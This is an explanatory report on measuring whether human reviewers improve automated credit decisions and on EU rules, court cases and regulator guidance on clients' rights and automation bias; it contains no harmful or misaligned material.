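A lender that gives its reviewers more time or a better screen still has to check whether its decisions have become more accurate. Under the definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, oversight is effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

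The lender can calculate the override rate (the share of all scores that reviewers change) from its records alone. It has to know which scores were wrong to calculate the hit rate (the share of wrong scores that reviewers catch) and the wrong override rate (the share of correct scores that reviewers overturn).

### A reassuring override rate

Suppose the lender's score is wrong for 500 of 10,000 applicants, a higher rate than assumed so far. Reviewers spend 4 minutes on each case, or 667 hours in total. They catch 40% of the wrong scores (200) and overturn 3% of the 9,500 correct ones (285). These figures and those in the calculations that follow are assumptions. For simplicity, each score leads to either a loan or a refusal, so overturning a wrong score always corrects the result.

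The reviewers have changed 485 results, which is an override rate of 4.85%. They corrected 200 of the 500 original errors but added 285 new ones, so the lender now has 585 wrong results. A manager who knows that 5% of scores were wrong might still be pleased with the override rate.

Reviews with the same override rate can have almost any outcome. Starting from 500 errors, 485 overrides could leave as few as 15 if they all corrected wrong scores, or as many as 985 if they all overturned correct ones.

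A high rate of agreement is just as hard to interpret. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about the officers' independence. The lender's reviewers also agree with their system in 95% of cases, but they disagree with it in the wrong cases.

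In the earlier example, the break-even point for wrong overrides was about 1.5%. With the same symbols (*e* for the share of wrong scores, *h* for the hit rate and *w* for the wrong override rate), the condition here is

*w* < *eh* / (1 − *e*) = (0.05 × 0.40) / 0.95 ≈ 2.1%

At a hit rate of 40%, reviewers can therefore afford to overturn at most 200 of the 9,500 correct scores.

For the review to help, more than half of all overrides have to be right. At this lender, only 41% are. An experienced colleague could find this figure by re-examining the 485 overrides, without searching the other 9,515 files. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 160 hours. It would show whether the review helps, but not how many errors the reviewers missed.

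### Who pays for which error

Counting errors treats a wrongful refusal and a bad loan as equally serious, although they harm different people to different degrees. A wrongful refusal mainly harms the applicant. When a loan goes bad, the lender loses money and the borrower is left with a debt she can't repay.

Suppose a bad loan costs the lender €4,000 on average, and refusing a good applicant costs it €600 in lost profit. If the 200 errors that the reviewers caught were all bad loans, and the 285 they added were all wrongful refusals, the lender saves €800,000 and loses €171,000. Its accounts show a net gain of €629,000, even though the review wrongly denied 285 people loans. The lender should therefore count the two kinds of error separately before assigning a monetary value to either.

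### Fewer files and more time

The lender could instead have software flag 1,000 files for a closer look. Suppose these contain 250 of the 500 errors and reviewers spend 20 minutes on each file.

| | Every file | Flagged files only |
|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Time per file | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total time | 667 hours | 333 hours |
| Wrong scores in these files | 500 | 250 |
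| Wrong scores caught | 200 (40%) | 175 (70%) |
| Correct scores overturned | 285 (3%) | 30 (4%) |
| Overrides as a share of all applications | 4.85% | 2.05% |
| Wrong results left among all applications | 585 | 355 |

The selective review takes half as long as the full review and leaves 230 fewer errors. It catches fewer wrong scores (175 against 200), but makes up for this by introducing far fewer errors into correct ones, mainly because reviewers see only 750 correct scores.

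The result depends heavily on how well the software selects files for review. If it picked 1,000 files at random, they would contain about 50 errors. Reviewers with the same skill would catch 35 of these and overturn 38 correct scores, so the lender would end up with 503 errors after 333 hours of work.

A simulation of payment errors in SNAP, the US food aid programme, also supports reviewing cases that the AI did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compares reviewing only flagged cases with combining flagged and ordinary reviews. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target with flagged cases alone and 25 with both kinds of review, because ordinary reviewers can find errors that the AI missed.

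The other 9,000 applicants now receive decisions that no person has examined, and 250 of those decisions are wrong. All 9,000 decisions are solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, so the lender needs an exception for them, even though the selective review is more accurate overall.

### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to say so

Reviewers can catch a larger share of the AI's errors by getting better at recognising them, or just by overriding more often. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study oversight. The paper distinguishes sensitivity, how well people can detect errors, from response bias, how readily they report an error given the same evidence.

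*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to people who check AI-assisted work. With *h* and *w* as before,

*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*w*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*h*) + *z*(*w*)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity, *d*′, is 0 for someone who can't tell wrong scores from correct ones and rises with the ability to do so. The criterion, *c*, is higher for people who are more reluctant to override scores.

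For the lender's full review, *d*′ is 1.63 and *c* is 1.07, compared with 2.28 and 0.61 for the selective review. With 20 minutes and a better choice of files, reviewers are better at spotting errors (higher *d*′) and readier to act on them (lower *c*).

The theory also gives the best threshold for overriding a score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* expresses it as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence in the file is if the score is wrong than if it is correct. If overriding a correct score does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, the threshold is the number of correct scores divided by the number of wrong ones. For the full review that is 9,500 / 500, or 19, so a reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least 19 times as probable with a wrong score as with a correct one.

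The reviewers in the example override much too early, at a ratio of about 5.7. If they kept the same ability but waited for a ratio of 19, they would catch only about 80 wrong scores but spoil only about 41 correct ones, leaving the lender with roughly 461 errors and an override rate of 1.2%. These figures assume the usual textbook model, in which the strength of the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width. Even with ideal judgement about when to override, reviewers who spend four minutes on each file would remove fewer than 40 of the 500 errors. They would need more time or information to do much better.

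The threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing an error does five times as much harm as changing a correct result, the ratio falls from 19 to 3.8, and the same reviewers are slightly too reluctant to intervene. Management should decide how to weigh these harms, because otherwise each reviewer will do so privately.

The threshold should also differ between flagged and unflagged files. For the 1,000 flagged files it is 750 / 250, or 3, whereas for the rest it would be 35. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) also concludes, more generally, that people who work with an alarm do best with two criteria, one for when it has raised an alert and another for when it hasn't. Reviewers can use two thresholds only if the lender tells them roughly how often a flag is justified.

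*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement with the AI do not reveal whether a screen has changed how much evidence people demand. In two online experiments reported in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, people checked information that an AI had extracted. The information they received beforehand and the way the screen presented the task both significantly changed how well they found errors. A lender that tests a new screen should therefore calculate *d*′ and *c* for the old and new versions.

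### Planting errors in the queue

The lender can measure the hit rate by placing seeded errors, which are cases it knows to be wrong, in the reviewers' queue and checking how many they notice. For example, it might invent an applicant with steady pay and no debts, then put another invented person's debts in her credit file. The software has to recognise the test case after the review so that the case never produces a real contract or credit record. AESIA's guideline keeps deliberate errors out of live work altogether, but no client can receive the wrong decision if the applicant is invented.

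Airports have long used a similar method, in which software projects pictures of guns or bombs onto X-ray images of real bags. Many countries require it. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airports also use the results to identify officers who detect too few threats. They warn that the images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. Loan reviewers would also soon learn to recognise test files if every invented applicant used the same bank.

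Test cases may also make people better at finding real errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar shapes. In an experiment with 32 participants, adding test displays with feedback raised the hit rate on the real displays from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. In an earlier experiment with two target letters, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the test displays. If the lender plants only mixed-up credit files, its reviewers may not get better at noticing forged payslips.

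The lender shouldn't count on the same improvement. Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit to targets seeming more common, and adding their test displays doubled the share of displays with a target. Planting 100 errors among 10,000 applications, 500 of which already have wrong scores, raises the share of wrong cases only from 5% to about 6%.

A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 seeded errors, their true hit rate is probably between 31% and 50% (a 95% confidence interval). If they catch 160 of 400, the range narrows to between 35% and 45%. Results for individual reviewers are much less certain. If five reviewers get 20 seeded errors each and one catches 8, her true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 61%, so differences in a monthly ranking of reviewers would mostly be due to chance.

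The lender also needs test cases with correct scores, because seeded errors can't measure how often reviewers overturn a correct score. If reviewers overturn 3 out of 100 of these cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 8%. The break-even rate is 2.1%, so the lender still wouldn't know whether its review does more good than harm. It would need about 1,400 such cases to tell 3% from 2.1% reliably, so re-examining actual overrides usually takes less work.

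Very small tests can also make *d*′ infinite, because a reviewer who catches 5 out of 5 errors has a hit rate of 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a common correction that adds half a case to the hits and one case to the total, giving 5.5 / 6, or 92%.

Seeding works particularly well for letters. The lender can plant drafts with an old deadline, a missing complaints address or a reason that played no part in the refusal, and count how many of each type reviewers catch. For the credit score, the lender can plant only factual errors, because it cannot create a test case of an applicant who looks like a poor risk but would have repaid.

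### Reading finished files again

An independent second reading, which the EDPS describes as a parallel form of the "four-eyes principle", can also measure the first reviewer's work. In a blind re-review, the lender has a random sample of finished files read again in this way. For real applications, this shows how often the score was wrong, how many errors the first reviewer caught and how many correct results she made wrong.

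Measurement is again difficult because wrong scores are rare. A random sample of 500 files would take 167 hours to review at 20 minutes a file, and would contain about 25 wrong scores. If the first reviewers had caught 10 of them, their true hit rate could be anywhere from 23% to 59%. The lender can learn more from the same effort by sampling heavily where it expects errors, then weighting the results to represent all applications.

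The second reader will also miss some errors. Errors that both miss are not counted, so the first reviewer's hit rate looks better than it is.

Blind re-review also shows whether the seeded errors were realistic. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on software security, Ghanem (2026) proposes dividing the share of a machine's own errors that a checker misses by the share of independently seeded errors that the checker misses. If reviewers miss 60% of the real errors but only 40% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 1.5, and the seeded test overstates how well they catch real errors.

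### Time per case

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI programming agents, separates three things that firms easily confuse: how thorough people thought they were, what they visibly did to check the work, and whether they fixed a defect the researchers had planted. Time per case is a measure of visible behaviour. A reviewer may spend ten minutes on a file and still miss that it combines two people's records, or may leave the file open while doing something else.

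Very short times are more informative, because nobody can compare a payslip, a bank statement and a credit file in 15 seconds. The lender should look at the whole distribution of times, not just the average, because an average of 4 minutes could mean that reviewers spend 30 seconds on half the files and 7.5 minutes on the other half. If they also catch far fewer seeded errors in the quick half, the lender has good evidence that they need more time.

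### Differences between clients

A hit rate of 40% may be an average of very different rates for different groups. Suppose 400 of the 500 wrong scores concern applicants born in the country and 100 concern immigrants. If reviewers catch 45% of the errors in the first group and 20% in the second, they catch 180 and 20 errors, or 40% overall. An immigrant with a wrong score is then less than half as likely as an applicant born in the country to have it corrected.

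Seeded errors allow a fairly clean test of whether reviewers catch mistakes equally often for applicants of different apparent ethnicity. The lender prepares each invented file in two versions that differ only in the applicant's name and place of birth, and gives them to different reviewers. The test doesn't require data on any real client's ethnicity. Fifty files in each version would usually be enough to detect a 25-percentage-point gap in the share of errors caught, but not a 10-point gap.

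Wrong overrides need the same breakdown, since reviewers may also be quicker to overturn a correct score for some applicants than for others. Langer, Baum and Schlicker note that anyone who measures how well people detect unfairness first has to choose a standard of fairness. The lender should record its choice before it looks at the results.

### Records a supervisor could ask for

The AI Act's duty to keep automatically generated logs does not guarantee that any of these figures exist. *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's data protection authority (the ICO), does not bind EU firms, but it goes further by advising firms to log each override with its reasons, document how they choose their test samples, and set target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances. It also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

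According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, because their decisions may count as solely automated.

Banks that calculate their capital requirements with their own rating models already keep part of this record. The EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment of defaulted exposures* tell them to document the size, reason and date of each override, and who made and approved it. They also have to set a maximum override rate for each model and compare the model's performance before and after overrides. Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires them to analyse how loans with overridden ratings performed, broken down by the person responsible for the override.

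These rules exist to keep banks solvent, so a lender shouldn't copy them unchanged into its loan decisions. The EBA wants to limit overrides that lower a risk estimate, but not those that make it more cautious. That limit would apply to a reviewer who lowers the nurse's risk estimate to correct for the mixed-up credit file. Performance data also leaves out everyone the bank refused.

A supervisor who wants to know whether reviews protect clients could ask for the following.

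| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Each score, the reviewer's first judgement, the final result and the reason | How often reviewers depart from the score, and in which direction |
| Re-examination of a sample of overrides | Whether more than half were right |
| Seeded-error results, with the number and type of cases | The hit rate and how certain it is |
| Blind re-review of ordinary files | Errors that reviewers missed, and whether the seeded cases were realistic |
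| Time per file and files per reviewer | Whether reviewers could have read the documents |
| The same results by client group | Whether some clients get less protection |
| Changes made after a poor result | Whether the lender acts on its own figures |

The supervisor should also read some actual cases alongside the numbers, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends.

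No EU rule yet sets a minimum hit rate. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare cheap checklists that may pass an arrangement that doesn't work with experiments that test whether overseers detect and correct errors but are expensive and hard to transfer between workplaces. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding experiments where its results are unclear. They also warn that, without testable standards, a firm can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. A lender can guard against that by writing down, before the first test, the hit rate below which it will reduce caseloads or stop using the score.

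## Answering a client who challenges a decision

A refused applicant may spot an error that review and testing have missed, because she knows her own finances. Suppose the lender sent Ms Novak her letter without correcting it. The letter gave a low income and a missed card payment as the reasons for her refusal, though neither had counted against her. In early December 2026 she writes back that she earns a good salary. She asks for the real reason and for a person to look at her application again.

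Four provisions of EU law may help her.

| Provision | When it applies | What the client can get | Usable since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22(3) GDPR | A solely automated decision under the contract or consent exception | Human intervention, and a chance to put her case and contest the decision | May 2018 |
| Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | At least for solely automated decisions | Meaningful information about the logic involved | May 2018 |
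| Article 18(8) Consumer Credit Directive | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | An explanation, a chance to put her case, and a review | 20 November 2026, where national law is in place |
| Article 86 AI Act | A decision with serious effects, based on a listed high-risk system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably not before 2 December 2027 |

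### Which rights Ms Novak has

Both GDPR rights depend largely on whether a person had any real influence on the refusal. If nobody did, the lender must have someone review the case when Ms Novak asks. The review must be meaningful in the sense of the 2018 guidelines and consider anything she has added. The GDPR gives the lender a month to respond, or three for complex requests.

Lenders may find it easier to automate lawfully than the guidelines suggest. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* describes how the company Unsere Wasserkraft defended its automated credit checks on 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month. It argued that manual checks of 30 minutes each would take about 18 full-time employees, and the Austrian authorities accepted that automation was necessary for its contracts. (The credit agency involved, KSV1870, could not show that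 any exception covered its own scoring.)

The Consumer Credit Directive gives clients more protection. Article 18(8) of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. Ms Novak therefore has these rights even if a reviewer read her whole file and reached an independent decision. A lender whose staff check every refusal must still review the decision again when a client objects.

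She can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. She can also ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal. The two reviews may have different results, because a lender could correct her score and still refuse if it no longer offers 60-month loans. The directive's preamble confirms that a review need not end in a loan. The reviewer also may not approve a loan out of sympathy, since Article 18(6) allows credit only where the client is likely to repay.

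Under Article 18(9), the refusal must tell the client about her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. According to the preamble, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit database should also identify the database and the types of data it considered. The nurse with someone else's debts on her file would then know where to have them removed.

The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. It binds member states rather than private lenders, so clients generally need a national law that implements it. Many countries were late to implement it. MLex's *EU tells more than 20 countries to apply consumer finance laws* (2026) reports that the Commission warned them on 30 January, and CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* lists 23 countries, including Germany, France and the Netherlands.

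Austria has since passed a law that took effect on 20 November, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a statement by Austria's retail association, the Handelsverband. Spain missed the deadline, and in October the Commission gave it two months to adapt its rules, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026). In a country without a new law, courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but Ms Novak may have to rely on the GDPR instead.

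### Article 86 has little effect yet

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but not to a review, when a deployer bases a decision on a listed high-risk system.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the July 2026 amendment did not postpone it. But the amendment did postpone the rules that classify listed uses as high-risk, including Article 6, until 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender can argue that it has no high-risk system and therefore owes no explanation under the AI Act. A client could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, but that seems the weaker argument while the classification rules do not apply.

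Article 86 may not add much for borrowers after that date either. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the Consumer Credit Directive largely does. The exemption for systems already on the market may also cover Article 86. Article 86 should matter more in life insurance. If an underwriter reads an AI system's risk assessment and then refuses cover, the client has no right to an explanation under Article 22 of the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

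### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading case on what an explanation must contain concerned a phone contract for €10 a month. An Austrian mobile phone company refused the contract to a woman known as CK, relying on an automated credit check by the agency Bisnode, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the check. The agency appealed. In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had breached the GDPR, because it had neither given CK meaningful information nor adequately explained why it couldn't.

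That ruling was final, but CK still had no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, thought the agency had already told her enough. She challenged the city before Vienna's administrative court, which noticed a contradiction. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) recounts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his advisory opinion to the Court of Justice, that the agency had sent CK information showing a particularly high credit rating. Yet according to the profile it had actually generated, she couldn't afford even €10 a month. The information she received could therefore hardly have explained the calculation that led to her refusal.

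The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information CK needed. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula and an account of how the agency obtained each value in the formula. The expert also wanted the agency to supply information on at least 25 comparable people, to check whether the explanation was accurate. The agency maintained that its algorithm was a trade secret, and the Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

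According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that a firm must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the client can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Sending her an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

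*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, explains that the Court linked this information to the right to contest a decision. CK could not argue against her rating without knowing what it was based on. Likewise, a lender's explanation is too vague if the client still can't tell which fact to dispute after reading it.

The Court held that the agency could not refuse to disclose information simply by citing trade secrets. A firm that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the client may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when access would reveal a trade secret.

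CK might therefore never see the weights in the formula, but an authority or court can compare the explanation with the real calculation. She could not do this herself, and it matters a great deal when the two contradict each other.

Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association. It warned that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough and that the answer must address the individual's own case. By then, more than five years had passed since the 2019 ruling, longer than most people would pursue a dispute over a €10 contract.

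### An answer for Ms Novak

Under this standard, the lender could write:

> The main reason was the 60-month term, followed by the amount and your recent change of address. Your income counted in your favour, and the missed card payment did not affect the decision. We estimated a 21% risk that you would not repay, and our limit is 15%. For a 36-month loan, we would have estimated 13%.

To get the last figure, the lender has to run the model again with a 36-month term. It can't just take the 9 percentage points that the long term added in the breakdown of her score, subtract them from 21% and tell her 12%, because those points compare her 60 months with the terms of other applicants, not with 36 months.

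The reply reveals very little of the formula, and Ms Novak can test the reply by applying for a 36-month loan. If the lender bought the score, it will need the software company to supply a breakdown and a recalculation for each client who asks, so the contract should require this.

### Fines for poor answers

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced in *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) that it had fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately meeting its duties to inform customers and give them access to information. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers despite their good credit standing, and the customers had asked for the reasons. The announcement describes the duty in the words of Article 15(1)(h), as one to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

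The authority did not say that the company broke the law by automating the decisions or refusing the cards. It reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve how it handles such requests. The company accepted the fine.

In May 2023, Berlin's data protection authority had fined a bank €300,000 for a similar failure. The entry *Deutsche Kreditbank* in Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, identifies the bank and lists breaches of Article 22(3), Article 15(1)(h) and the general duty of transparency. The case began with a complaint from one customer whose credit card application the bank had rejected automatically.

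### Why a second look may work better

When a client objects, the reviewer often learns something that was not included in the score or known to the first reviewer. Ms Novak might explain that she chose 60 months only because the website suggested it, and that she can afford higher payments. At 8% interest, a 36-month loan would cost her about €376 a month instead of €243. The reviewer can then check her payslips and rent to see whether she can afford the higher amount.

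An objection can also be evidence of an error, since people who know that a stated debt isn't theirs have more reason to object. The Hamburg research institute iff's *Zu viel Standardisierung führt zu ungerechtfertigter Verweigerung von Krediten* (2024) reports that banks and online retailers estimate about 6% of credit refusals to be unjustified. At that rate, if wrongly reversing a refusal does as much harm as wrongly upholding one, a reviewer should reverse an ordinary refusal only when the evidence is at least about 16 times as likely if the refusal was wrong as if it was right. If 30% of challenged refusals are wrong, the threshold for those falls to about 2.3 times. A reviewer who requires equally strong evidence in both cases will therefore reverse too few of the challenged refusals.

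EU law doesn't require lenders to publish how often such reviews change the result, so the most useful figures come from Britain. Large banks there began to let small firms appeal against refused loans in April 2011, and in the first year they reversed about four in ten of the decisions that firms challenged. Those were business loans, and firms with a good case were probably more likely to appeal.

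Disputes over credit data seem to succeed even more often. In a 2013 study, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 consumers check their credit reports with expert help. About a quarter found an error that might affect their score, and roughly four in five of those who filed a dispute got some correction. But the score changed for only about one in eight participants, so many of the corrections would not have changed a loan decision.

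### Why it may not be enough

The American consumers checked their reports because researchers had recruited them. Most refused applicants do nothing, and some will apply elsewhere or assume the bank must be right. Suppose 60 of the lender's 3,000 refused applicants (2%) ask for a review each month. If 30% of these 60 refusals are wrong and reviewers correct two thirds of those errors, the lender reverses 12 decisions a month.

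If 6% of all refusals are unjustified, that makes 180 a month, and 168 of those still stand. A manager who saw only that one review in five changed the result might miss this and conclude that the safeguard works well.

The clients who challenge a decision may not be the ones the score disadvantages most. Writing an objection takes time, confidence and a good command of the language. An immigrant with a short credit history may have a stronger case than Ms Novak but never object.

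An objection is less useful when the client has been given a false reason for the decision. Ms Novak was told that her income was too low, so she would naturally send payslips. These can't help, because her income already counted in her favour. She needs the correct explanation before she puts her case. A lender that explains the decision and reviews it in one step will often review the wrong evidence.

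The second reviewer is also as prone to automation bias as anyone who countersigns after seeing the score and a colleague's conclusion. If the objection contains no new facts, she may have no better basis for deciding than the first reviewer had.

### Carrying out the review

Neither the GDPR nor the directive prescribes a procedure. For Ms Novak, a sound one might run as follows:

1. The lender sends her the true reasons and asks what she disputes or wants to add. It lets her answer by phone as well as in writing.
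2. It gives the case to someone who took no part in the refusal and can reverse it without a manager's approval.
3. The reviewer reads the application and the new material, and records a view before opening the score and her colleague's decision.
4. She checks disputed facts at their source. If a debt belongs to someone else, she asks the credit agency to correct it and has the score recalculated.
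5. She decides whether the assessment was right and, separately, whether the lender should offer a loan. For Ms Novak, this includes whether she can afford €376 a month.
6. The reply deals with each point she raised, gives the reasons for the result and tells her where she can complain.
7. The lender looks for the same error in files that nobody has challenged.

The last step could help far more people than the review itself. If the nurse's objection reveals that the software mixes up people with the same name and birth year, the lender can search for every refusal that fits that pattern. At 45 minutes each, 60 reviews a month take only 45 hours, so there should be time for the search.

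The reply often shows that a review was empty. It arrives within minutes, repeats the wording of the first letter or fails to address the documents the client sent. Sometimes the lender has only run the same data through the same model again and reports that the result "has been confirmed". The lender's records may show that the reviewer never opened the attachments or could only recommend a reversal.

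A long run without reversals is another warning sign. Even if only 6% of the challenged refusals were wrong and reviewers caught half of those, the chance of 100 reviews in a row without a reversal would be only about 5%. A high reversal rate is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the second reviewers are good, that the first ones are careless, or that the lender gives in to anyone who complains twice.

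## How regulators have dealt with automation bias

European regulators have dealt with automation bias in three ways, which they usually combine. If a lender's reviewers never reverse a refusal, for example, a regulator could tell the lender to train them better, examine whether they influence decisions at all, or hold management responsible for the wrong refusals regardless of who signed them. Most of what regulators have published is guidance, and some of it doesn't mention automation bias.

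### Training people to doubt the machine

ESMA's *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a statement on investment services for private clients, puts over-reliance first in its list of risks. ESMA warned that both firms and clients may rely too much on AI and neglect human judgement, which is especially risky in markets that AI can't predict well.

ESMA expects firms to train relevant staff, particularly those in control functions, in the risks of AI as well as its use. Staff should learn to recognise bad data, biased algorithms and unintended consequences. ESMA does not ask firms to teach staff about their own tendency to defer to AI.

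The statement also covers tools that management doesn't know about. For example, an adviser may paste a client's question into ChatGPT on his own initiative. The firm has no record of the exchange and no control over what the adviser sees, so his caution is almost the only safeguard. This is a good argument for training, because employees can apply it wherever they use AI.

ESMA's statement, which it called "initial guidance", interprets binding investment rules but does not itself bind firms. It does not cover consumer loans.

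EIOPA, the insurance authority, gives insurers similar advice in its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025). It asks for enough training to make human oversight effective, adapted to each person's role. EIOPA wants staff to look for bias in the system's output, but the opinion never mentions automation bias or over-reliance.

EIOPA's opinion is addressed to national supervisors and sets no new requirements. It leaves out high-risk systems, so it covers motor insurance pricing and health claims but not life insurance pricing. In August 2027, two years after publication, EIOPA plans to look at how supervisors are applying it.

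The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives much more detailed advice. Its 2025 paper on human oversight recommends training people on cases in which the system was wrong, and cites research showing that direct experience of such failures can reduce automation bias. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, includes exercises based on known failures, periodic tests of how well people decide without the system, and rotation between tasks so that people don't get too used to the system.

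The EDPS also wants organisations to reconsider their oversight whenever they update the system, because a change in its logic can make reviewers' earlier training obsolete. For example, a lender might teach its reviewers that the credit score underrates people with short credit histories. If the software company then fixes the problem and nobody tells the reviewers, they will keep correcting an error that no longer exists and approve loans that clients can't repay.

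A lender can start training its reviewers tomorrow, on the client letter as well as the score, without waiting for its supplier to redesign anything. The clinicians who caught two thirds of an AI's errors on knee scans had seen examples of its mistakes beforehand. But the bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory model as readily as a fair one, even though the researchers had warned them about it. So a lender would do better to show reviewers 20 wrong scores and let them work out what went wrong than to add a paragraph on automation bias to the manual.

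Supervisors can already check for some training. Jens Obermöller, a director-general at BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, said in July that BaFin would look at whether firms were taking measures to promote AI literacy, according to PYMNTS's *German Financial Regulator BaFin to Monitor Banks’ AI Use* (2026). Because the AI Act no longer requires firms to ensure a particular level of literacy, BaFin can check whether a bank has tried to promote it, but can't insist that the bank's reviewers have learned to find errors.

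### Looking for the reviewer's influence

Data protection authorities are concerned with what the reviewer contributed to the decision. The Dutch authority's consultation document, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks meaningful human intervention. Automation bias can therefore have legal consequences under the GDPR, even though the regulation never mentions it.

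The EDPS explains that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Its paper describes a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the tool, and critics feared that its classifications had in effect become the decisions.

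The EDPS therefore recommends a "presumption of automation by default" wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation should treat the system as if it operated on its own and set up effective oversight accordingly. The lender would plan its safeguards as if a signature added no protection. This is stricter than the approach of the Amsterdam District Court, which accepted that two Uber employees had to agree but did not find out what they had checked.

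A lender could borrow from the checklist in the EDPS paper. It suggests reporting error detection and override rates to management, limiting each person's workload per shift, introducing artificial errors where this can't harm anyone, and auditing a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%. The checklist isn't a formal test of compliance, and the paper expressly offers no legal interpretation. The EDPS also supervises the EU's own institutions rather than banks.

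To show that a decision was solely automated, an authority only has to establish that the reviewer had no influence on it, not why she agreed with the score, as it would to prove automation bias. The client is entitled to the same protection whether she trusted the machine, was short of time or feared her manager. Article 22 of the GDPR is also binding law and applies to loan decisions today.

But a reviewer can influence decisions and still make them worse. In the earlier example, reviewers overturned 485 scores and increased the lender's total errors, yet those 485 decisions were clearly not solely automated. If an authority counted overrides as evidence of real review, lenders might be tempted to have their staff change a few results a day. The EDPS considers oversight effective only if it improves outcomes, but Article 22 does not require this.

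### Holding the firm to account

Financial supervisors are used to dealing with a firm's management, and their guidance on AI also focuses on management. ESMA holds management bodies responsible for a firm's decisions "irrespective of whether those decisions are taken by people or AI-based tools". It expects firms to check the information that goes into an AI system, monitor what clients receive, and keep records of how they use AI and of related complaints.

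EIOPA holds insurers responsible for the AI systems they use, including those they buy. Insurers may outsource some of the oversight but remain responsible for it. EIOPA treats human oversight as one of six areas of risk management, alongside fairness, data governance, record keeping, explainability, and accuracy and security. Measures in one area can make up for weaknesses in another.

This flexibility could backfire when a model is too complex to explain fully. EIOPA suggests stronger guardrails and more human oversight in such cases, but a reviewer who can't see why the model set a price has little to check it against. More oversight may then only add sign-offs without catching more errors. Testing the model's results across many clients would better compensate for the lack of an explanation.

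In November 2025, the European Banking Authority published a comparison of the AI Act with EU banking and payments law, focusing on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, although banks would have to do some work to fit the two sets of rules together. The comparison is not binding and adds no duty to address over-reliance on AI. For now, it leaves banks to deal with the problem under existing rules on governance and models, which are mainly meant to keep banks solvent.

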